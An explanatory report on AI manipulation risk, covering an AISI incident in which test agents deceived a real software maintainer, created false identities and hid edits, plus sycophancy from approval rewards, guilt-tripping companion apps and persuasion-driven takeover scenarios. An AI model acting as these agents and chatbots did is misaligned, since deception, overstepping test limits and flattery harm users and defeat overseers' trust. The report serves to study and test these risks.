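The Burke Institute's operators used a model to help them mislead people, but manipulation can also occur without a malicious user. A model may deceive someone to complete an innocent task, or a company may build a product that manipulates its customers because doing so is profitable. AISI treats these as different problems, listing criminal misuse, autonomous systems and human influence as separate areas of risk.

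The table applies each route to a bank.

| Route | Example | What to test | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A fraudster has a model pose as the bank and frighten customers into transferring money | How well the model manipulates when told to, and how often it refuses | The developer, and platforms that detect and ban the fraudster |
| An agent acting on its own | An agent told to finish the month's paperwork invents a deadline to hurry a customer's signature | How often the model manipulates when nobody has asked it to | The developer that trains the model, and the bank that gives it access to customers |
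| Commercial incentives | The bank tunes its chatbot to increase sign-ups, and the chatbot learns to play on customers' fears | What the finished product does to its users over weeks or months | The bank, but also regulators and outside researchers, since the bank profits |

### An agent that tried to deceive a software maintainer

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well agents could solve security challenges on simulated computer networks, with 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

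In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, had to approve the change. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer still refused. The agent also sent files and messages to other people to get them to run harmful code. AISI has found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm.

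The agent chose to deceive without being told to, but it was trying to solve the challenge AISI had given it. The incident is therefore weaker evidence for the more alarming possibility of a model with hidden aims, and the remedies it suggests are more ordinary. AISI plans to restrict agents' internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that each task has a legitimate solution.

### What the incident reveals about propensity

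The incident shows that a current model can attempt sustained deception of a real person without being instructed to, which AISI had not seen so clearly before. The incident does not show how often models behave this way.

The behaviour occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but the rate differed widely between models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must be Mythos 5's. That is 21 per cent of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The remaining five models showed no such behaviour in 44 runs between them, but about nine runs each is too few to show that any of them is safe.

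Even the 21 per cent is hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. Most of the 19 actions were part of this kind of connected activity. If one agent's decision made the next agent's easier, the nine runs provide much less evidence than nine independent decisions would.

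The conditions were also unusual. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told them what they were forbidden to do online. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules, which probably encouraged it to look for one outside them. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

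AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. A model that lies to people it takes for characters in an exercise has a different fault from one that lies to a stranger it knows is real. The maintainer would have suffered the same harm either way, so a developer would have to correct both faults, but probably by different methods.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. This seems unlikely, because AISI is a government body with nothing to sell and its account is fairly unflattering to AISI. In it, AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

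The incident is weak evidence of how effectively AI systems can manipulate people, since the attempt to win over the maintainer failed. Better evidence comes from AISI's experiments with games in which players try to extract secrets from each other. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that AI systems were better at this than people in a study of 16,000 participants, who had an incentive to keep their information from an AI. Because the game called for deception, a developer would also want to know how often a model deceives people when the task doesn't call for it.

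Testers could find out more safely by giving agents difficult tasks in which a simulated person stands in the way, then counting how often the agents deceive that person. Some of the tasks should be impossible, since agents are probably most likely to cheat on those. OpenAI's payment game can't test this because it instructs the model to be a con artist.

### Experts who adopted an agent's preferences

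An agent can also influence people without deceiving them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 professionals who specialise in estimating causes and effects from data. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, assessing a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service, then recommended either extending the service to all farms or ending it.

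The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of cost. For each participant, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that answer.

Participants chose the agent's answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The agent's support therefore raised the probability of choosing an answer by about 72 percentage points, from 14 to 86 per cent. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

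The agent also had an assigned preference about the final recommendation, but this had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance. However, its preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but the result makes sense because the choice of how to measure a programme's success strongly influences whether it is judged successful.

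The participants' accounts gave little sign of this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture. A developer that surveyed its users about manipulation would have the same problem.

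The researchers chose the agent's preferences, so the agent was not acting on its own. But models have preferences that nobody assigns them. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that an agent given no preferences made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs. It also notes that the study used a single task with artificial data, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

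Whether the agent manipulated anyone is debatable. It told no lies, and participants could have asked for the case against its view. Yet it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other answer, and it usually stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. The participants may also have been sensible to defer to it. Serious flaws appeared in 6 per cent of the analyses made with AI and 55 per cent of those made without it, and analysts have good reason to listen to a generally reliable assistant.

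The stronger worry is about many analysts using the same model. If a hundred teams adopt its preference, their agreement looks like a hundred independent judgements but is closer to one. Herdağdelen and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI safety research, where human judgement is supposed to be a check on the models.

Two other studies give mixed evidence on who might resist. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Eder et al., 2026), people who rated their own expertise lower were more susceptible to an AI's recommendations. But experience did not reliably protect the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study. They knew statistics but were new to farming, so they may have lacked the farming knowledge they needed to object. Eder et al. also found that people often noticed when an AI had tailored its case to their circumstances and admitted that this influenced them, but they seemed to resist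 it little.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants donated about the same amount whether they had consulted an AI, another person or nobody. Participants judged the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Claude did raise donations in the experiment with professional canvassers, where it had instructions to do so. People may also have firmer views about their own money than about how to measure crop yields.

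### How training on approval rewards flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. It can arise without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots partly to produce replies that earn high ratings, so if people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, the model learns to agree.

Suppose a user describes a business plan with an obvious flaw, and a developer scores two possible replies by this rule:

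reward = quality score + weight × share of users who approve

For example, an honest reply might have a quality score of 8 and please 60 per cent of users, while a flattering reply scores 6 and pleases 90 per cent. If the total score is quality plus the approval rate times a weight, the honest reply scores higher at a weight of 5 (11 to 10.5), and the flattering reply scores higher at a weight of 10 (15 to 14). Increasing the weight on approval is enough to produce flattery, even though the developer has not asked for it.

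On 25 April 2025, ten days after dropping persuasion from its Tracked Categories, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

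OpenAI's tests before the release had missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The users' approval was particularly poor evidence because behaviour that won approval was part of the problem.

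Anthropic has since published evidence that approval can be misleading in ordinary use. It used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for replies that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. One example is a reply that confirms without caveats that someone has a rare disease. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, most often because Claude had endorsed what the user already thought. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have almost 800 such cases daily. The rates were lower for values, at about 1 in 2,100, and for actions, at about 1 in 6,000.

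In a separate sample of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretting it. It stayed high when users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. A model trained on these ratings would therefore learn to avoid some mistakes, but it could be rewarded for others that users never notice.

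Anthropic mainly measured the potential for harm. Among conversations that users rated, those with such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic could not tell whether Claude, its users or their rating habits had changed. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users. Sycophancy had declined from one generation of Claude to the next.

### Companions that people want more and enjoy less

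AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. These products depend on users coming back, so a one-conversation test is a poor measure of their effects.

AISI ran a longer trial in which about 3,500 people talked to AI systems in varying amounts over a month. The researchers used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. This let them vary how relationship-seeking one model was, from acting like a tool to acting like a friend, and compare the effects on people.

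Over time, participants enjoyed the conversations less but wanted them more. Gausen describes a self-reinforcing pattern of attachment and distress at separation. Emotional conversations improved people's mood immediately but brought no lasting benefit to their psychological or social well-being. Such conversations might leave people worse off if they replace time with friends.

The pattern resembles addiction, in which craving can grow as pleasure fades. But enjoyment of almost any new product declines with familiarity, and a month is too short to show whether the wanting would persist. The lack of a lasting benefit also doesn't prove lasting harm. Still, the trial is much better evidence than a survey of companion users, since people who are already lonely may seek out companions.

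Participants became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking models. A test only for extreme behaviour, such as a chatbot declaring its love, could therefore miss the models people become most attached to. A company that tuned its product to maximise return visits might produce such a model without knowing why users kept returning.

Some companion apps also discourage users from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps in 2025. In 37 per cent of cases the app answered with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did.

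This is closer to manipulation than anything the agent did in the farming study. A companion that answers "goodbye" with a guilt trip pressures the user to stay without giving a reason. The harm from one farewell is tiny, however, and a company may not profit from it for long, because the same tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app. Companies that track only session length would notice that users stay longer but not that they resent it.

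### What the companies say

Replika, which makes one of the best-known companions, told Wired in 2025 that its product lets users log off easily and encourages breaks. Character.AI said that it had not reviewed the Harvard study and that it welcomed working with regulators. Later that year it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. In August 2025 it said that it judges ChatGPT by whether people accomplish what they came for, not by time spent or clicks. That is a better target than engagement, but a chatbot could meet it by confirming a user's belief that his family is plotting against him, if that is what he came for.

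Anthropic argues in part that users are not passively manipulated, since they ask Claude what to do and accept the answer with little resistance. It concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough, and recommends teaching people to recognise when they are giving up their own judgement. The argument has some merit, because a model that refused all personal advice would help nobody. But Anthropic chooses how Claude responds to dependent users, and it concedes that Claude went along with requests to be told what to do when it could have redirected them. The studies of labels and warnings cited by Eder et al. also give reason to doubt that awareness alone will protect people.

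### Why thresholds for misuse can miss both cases

Because Google DeepMind classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, it based its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro mainly on how well the model persuaded people when told to, rather than on the manipulative cues it used unprompted. The unprompted cues matter more for an agent that chooses to deceive or a companion that does so routinely.

The safeguards are also designed to stop malicious users. Identity checks and account bans would not have stopped the agent that targeted the software maintainer, because its user was AISI. Nor would they help when the company running the product benefits from the manipulation. Protecting a model's weights from theft would not help in either case.

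Google DeepMind exempts internal use from its safety-case rule for misuse. This makes sense if the danger comes from customers, but an agent with internet access can reach a stranger during testing, as AISI's agent did.

Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's standards of severe harm exclude most harm from AI companions. If a million people each became slightly more isolated, for example, that wouldn't clearly meet either standard, however long the isolation lasted. Anthropic acknowledges a related gap in its own safeguards, which operate mainly on single exchanges and can miss a pattern that develops over weeks.

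Other rules cover some of these cases. Google DeepMind has separate levels for misalignment, and the EU's ban on manipulative practices can apply to an exploitative AI companion whatever model it uses.

Lowering the misuse thresholds enough to catch every flattering chatbot would be a mistake, because it would halt many harmless releases and make a crossed threshold less informative. Tests of unprompted deception could instead help developers decide how much access to give an agent, even during development. Companion products need monitoring more like that of medicines after approval, with outside researchers who follow users for months and have the power to compare versions that the company would otherwise test only for engagement.

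## Could AI manipulation cause a catastrophe?

A companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye does some harm, but nothing on the scale that safety frameworks exist to prevent. Some researchers think harm from AI influence could eventually reach that scale. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) ranks superhuman persuasion among the most important AI capabilities to worry about, but notes that many people in AI safety treat it as one of many things to track. Tadepalli quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

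### The argument

The case has four premises:

1. AI influence can exceed that of the best human persuaders.
2. It can reach either very many people or the few who hold decisive power.
3. People's defences will not keep up.
4. The result would be severe and hard to reverse.

Linch focuses on AI's ability to manipulate and the consequences, while much of the argument about reach and defences comes from other writers. Linch considers superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs that leave people less able to handle the arrival of superhuman AI, or entrench preferences they would have abandoned after better reflection.

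Linch uses "superhuman" to mean meaningfully better than the best people in several respects. An AI that is much better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, China's first premier, would qualify. This is a lower threshold than OpenAI's old critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

Because all four premises have to hold, the conclusion is less certain than any of them. Someone who gives each premise a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 13 per cent (0.6⁴). A 13 per cent chance of catastrophe would still be alarming, so the argument can justify testing models even if its conclusion is probably false.

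After the November 2026 evidence that AI is accelerating AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans towards a pause in AI development as the greater priority. If automated research does come first, many dangerous abilities might arrive almost together, and a persuasion test would give little advance warning.

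### Four scenarios

| Scenario | Mechanism | People to persuade | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders help an AI or a small group take control | The AI wins the trust of people who run a company, a government or an army | One to a few dozen | Slow preparation, then possibly a sudden seizure |
| An election changes hands | The AI changes votes or turnout where the race is close | Hundreds to millions, depending on the margin | A campaign of weeks or months, then a sudden result |
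| Mass violence | The AI convinces people that another group threatens them, or that others will join an attack | One for an isolated attack, usually thousands for mass killing | Sudden |
| Damage to shared knowledge | False or one-sided beliefs spread, or people stop trusting reliable sources | Much of a population, or most experts in a field | Gradual, over years |

An AI that could not seize power itself might persuade people to give it power. Gausen describes influence over people as a weak link in other threats, including the theft of model weights and loss of control over AI. Levy, Yang and Pelrine surveyed eight researchers for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026). The researchers mostly rated such scenarios as realistic but disagreed about which was riskiest.

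The essay *powerful misaligned ais may be extremely persuasive* imagines a busy politician whose AI tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. The AI has usually been right, and the one time she ignored its warning, about an infrastructure bill, the mistake cost her state $40 million. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to confirm the story, but AI fabricated the report and wrote or amplified the emails. When she asks for opposing evidence, the AI shows her the weakest it can find. In other cases the AI might not need to change anyone's opinion of a plan, only their beliefs about what others will do, which Linch's definition of persuasion also includes. For example, it could convince each general that all the others support a coup.

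A very small number of voters can decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 269 of his voters could have reversed the result by switching to Al Gore. But a persuader who didn't know in advance which state would be so close would have had to reach far more people.

Mass violence has the clearest historical precedent. In Rwanda in 1994, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsis during a genocide that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Researchers still disagree about how much the broadcasts added to the killing, because militias and local officials were organising it at the same time.

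AI could damage shared knowledge without any bad intent. A well-meaning AI that argued better than any philosopher could win people over to a mistaken moral view, and they might have no independent way to check it. A chatbot has also pushed one claim on its users, though crudely. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* recalls that in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed quickly, but they might have missed a subtler slant.

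### The limits of argument

People can refuse to be persuaded. In the 2026 experiments, more than half of the volunteers who opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to some of the best models available. History also has few clear cases of extraordinary persuasive talent. Famous politicians have typically risen in one country at one moment, so it is hard to separate their skill from their luck.

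A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay about how little persuasive ability a takeover would require, argues that AI may have less room to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics. Persuasive skill has long affected people's reproductive success, so evolution has probably optimised the human mind far more for persuasion than for mathematics. The commenter isn't confident about this, given how well language models already argue.

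*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) suggests that AI could win over unwilling listeners by finding actions that really are in their interest and showing them the evidence, which Binder describes as the easiest way to get someone to do something. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, persuaded senators to swap, and gave them assignments they valued more. He learned who needed campaign money and who needed a particular vote. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they kept dealing with him because they benefited, and he gained influence in return.

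An AI that knew what thousands of people wanted could find many more such deals. Each person might prefer that the AI not become so powerful, but refusing her own deal would do almost nothing to stop it, and she would give up everything the deal offered her. On this account, even honest persuasion can concentrate power dangerously.

This is a good reply for the insider scenario, but it applies less to elections, where a persuader usually has little to offer each voter. It also depends on the AI having something to trade and permission to approach people, and its operators can restrict both. If Binder is right, some of the danger lies outside what developers call manipulation. Google DeepMind's automated judge checks for cues such as false promises and appeals to guilt, and it might find none when an AI truthfully offers a minister a deal.

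Linch's evidence on current models is mixed. Models are extremely persuasive in short text conversations, but businesses that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for white-collar work, while software companies have adopted it very quickly. If models were already better at selling than most salespeople, these businesses would probably have adopted them faster. AI is progressing quickly, so models' current persuasive ability may not be a good guide for long. However, persuasion experiments don't reliably show how fast that ability is growing, because researchers have changed the format and topics along with the models.

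### Reaching millions of people, or a few

The eight-week trial of stealth persuasion is the best evidence against the idea that a slanted chatbot could quietly change how a country votes. The group with the slanted chatbot held 92,308 sessions, but universal basic income came up in only two or three sessions per participant on average. Answers to a question resembling a ballot measure shifted by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after one openly persuasive conversation. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing. The researchers conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that regulators and customers would find open persuasion easier to oppose.

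But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that 1-point shift ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the trial was too small to rule out a 3-point shift, which would decide many elections. The same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised social media or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot may therefore have more influence on subjects that its users already want to discuss.

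Other evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests modest effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than human efforts, and notes that only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classed as AI-generated. It suggests that people may be harder to persuade when a mistake would have bad consequences for them.

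Supporters of the catastrophe argument can reply that real effects are often hard to attribute. The same report cites an estimate that consumer complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation. A company reading one complaint at a time wouldn't notice that. The reply is fair for small effects but less convincing for larger ones. If AI had moved a national vote by 10 points, pollsters would probably have noticed something odd, even if they couldn't explain it.

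None of this tests whether an AI could win over a few powerful people. A reader of *powerful misaligned ais may be extremely persuasive* objects that human advisers are often biased too, for instance in exaggerating threats from their own field, and that this has not been fatal to democracies. The author replies that an AI would advise many decision-makers at once, summarise what they read, and do much of the thinking they now use to check their advisers. The reader accepts that leaders would be tempted to defer to an AI that capable, but would call this deference to a competent adviser rather than persuasion.

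This distinction affects what developers should test. A minister may follow an AI's advice because it has been right a hundred times, without being given a persuasive argument or asking for one. A trial that measures how far strangers' opinions move in 14 minutes would reveal little about this kind of trust. The closest evidence comes from the professional analysts who, 86 per cent of the time, chose the answer their AI agent favoured.

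*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues from history that winning over a few people can be enough. It cites the enormous power gained by Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon against the view that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which society notices new ways of gaining influence and pushes back. It adds that an AI could back several ambitious people and concentrate on whoever made progress. If each of 100 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

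Those cases show that a takeover by persuasion and opportunism is possible, but not that anyone can engineer one reliably. The list leaves out everyone who tried and failed, and all three men also relied on armed force. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but the discovery of one plot would put people on guard against the other 99.

### Vigilance and competition

A short warning can reduce AI political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice before they talked to a model about politics. The notice explained that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, such as a prompt to persuade, and may present information selectively. It cut the change in attitudes by about half, with no detectable loss of trust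 in generative AI. Also telling people which way the model would argue had no measurable additional effect. But about half of the persuasive effect remained even though people had just read the warning, and the researchers did not test whether the protection lasts.

People may also be less vigilant with AI than with each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. Other experiments have found no difference, and the one on health conspiracies found the reverse, so the effect probably depends on the subject.

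Insiders would have to stay vigilant for much longer than a survey participant. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* points out that an AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while people may have to be on guard constantly. This is true if failed attempts have no consequences for the AI. If people catch 90 per cent of lies and restrict the AI the first time they catch one, it has only a 10 per cent chance of getting away with its first lie. The software maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code in July 2026 stopped that attempt, and AISI then tightened its controls. The defence depends more on people reporting what they catch and acting on it than on perfect judgement.

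Competing persuaders are another defence. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers behind the experiments with debaters and canvassers as saying that AI persuasion might consolidate influence among those who are already powerful, or might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with them. Binder thinks competition could limit how much any one AI gains, but that small advantages might compound until one AI was far ahead. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* adds that rival AIs might collude, or might never be in a position to expose each other's lies. Competition probably protects voters, who hear from many sides, better than it protects a minister who relies on one assistant for everything.

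Sceptics can also point to earlier panics. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's popcorn sales by flashing hidden messages on the screen, and later called the experiment a gimmick. After 2016 many people feared that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to manipulate voters with messages tailored to their personalities. Simon notes that this worry has recurred since, although personalising a model's answers does little to make them more persuasive in experiments. These episodes are a good reason to distrust dramatic claims about new media, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because researchers have repeatedly measured its persuasive effects in randomised trials, which nobody had done for Vicary's messages or Cambridge Analytica's methods.

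### Could people reverse the result?

Persuading people does not by itself give an AI control of anything. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many takeover stories suggest. He would rather focus on poorly controlled AI in military settings, partly because many of the remedies for that problem would also reduce the more extreme risks.

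Some writers have dropped force from their scenarios for a similar reason. In a fictional scenario about the head of an AI company, Kastner replaced a military coup with a gradual rise to political power through persuasion. Kastner reasoned that an AI capable of defeating the army could probably find a less heavy-handed method. In the story, the company's head can take credit for benefits that the AI seems to bring. A gradual rise avoids Steckler's objection about force, but it gives courts, voters and rivals more time to respond.

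It is also unclear what an AI could do with political power if it still needed people to run the economy. A reader of *slightly super persuasion will do* asks how an AI in that position would differ from a chief executive imposing a set of values. Another reader answers that the AI would convince everyone it was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. The result might then be irreversible, but persuasion would be only one step toward it.

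Automation could also reduce the need for persuasion. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders of institutions could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. A would-be dictator today has to win over soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI did their jobs, there would be fewer people to persuade. Persuasion may therefore matter most during a fairly short period, when AI is skilled enough to influence leaders but still depends on human cooperation.

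*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that comes from routes involving a head of government. Routes involving an AI company's leader alone account for only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could stop them. These figures rest largely on intuition, and because they cover every route to power, they are not estimates of the risk from persuasion. But they suggest that the people most worth protecting from AI influence are in governments as well as AI companies.

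### Deaths, dollars and institutions

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The harm must also be immediate or irremediable.

| Scenario | Deaths or losses on OpenAI's scale | Immediate or irremediable |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders help an AI or a small group take control | Plausible, though a takeover need not kill anyone | Yes, if the takeover lasts |
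| An election changes hands | Only if the new government causes them | Usually no, because voters can reverse the result later |
| Mass violence | Yes for mass killing, but not for most isolated attacks | Yes |
| Damage to shared knowledge | Only indirectly, for example if many people refuse a vaccine during an epidemic | Doubtful, because the harm is slow and partly reversible |

Mass violence meets the bar most clearly, but it may fail OpenAI's separate test that a risk be new, since a radio station could help incite it in 1994. The insider scenario is a stronger candidate. OpenAI's Research Category for long-range autonomy still covers part of it by mentioning social engineering, but that definition concerns an AI acting by itself, so it leaves out a small group that uses a model to win over officials.

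Whether changing an election result counts as a catastrophe depends on how many of its later consequences an assessor includes. If changing the winner added a 1 per cent chance of a war that killed 500,000 people, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths. Google DeepMind's threshold counts expected harm in this way, while OpenAI requires only a plausible threat model. But nobody can estimate the probability of such a war with any confidence, and almost any capability would qualify if assessors followed a long enough chain of events.

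A threshold based on deaths and money also misses direct harm to institutions. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services reported a covert online campaign for the front-runner. Nobody died, and Romanians voted again in May 2025. The episode was not severe by OpenAI's measure.

One great advantage of the measure is that people of different politics can usually agree on a death toll. By contrast, critics of the Romanian court thought annulling the vote damaged democracy more than the campaign had. Developers who had to judge harm to institutions might end up deciding which election results were legitimate. Shevlane and colleagues' broader standard, severe disruption of the political order, would be open to the same disputes.

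A narrower test would count manipulation as catastrophic only if people could no longer correct the harm through elections, courts and a free press. Most election scenarios would not qualify, because a candidate who wins with the help of a persuasive chatbot can lose the next election. A leader who uses AI to win over the officials who run elections might prevent a fair one, and that would count even if nobody died. Slow damage to shared knowledge would qualify only if people lost the ability to discover that they were wrong. Testers could not measure any of this directly before a model's release. They would have to infer it from what the model can do, much as they now infer possible deaths from its answers about virology.
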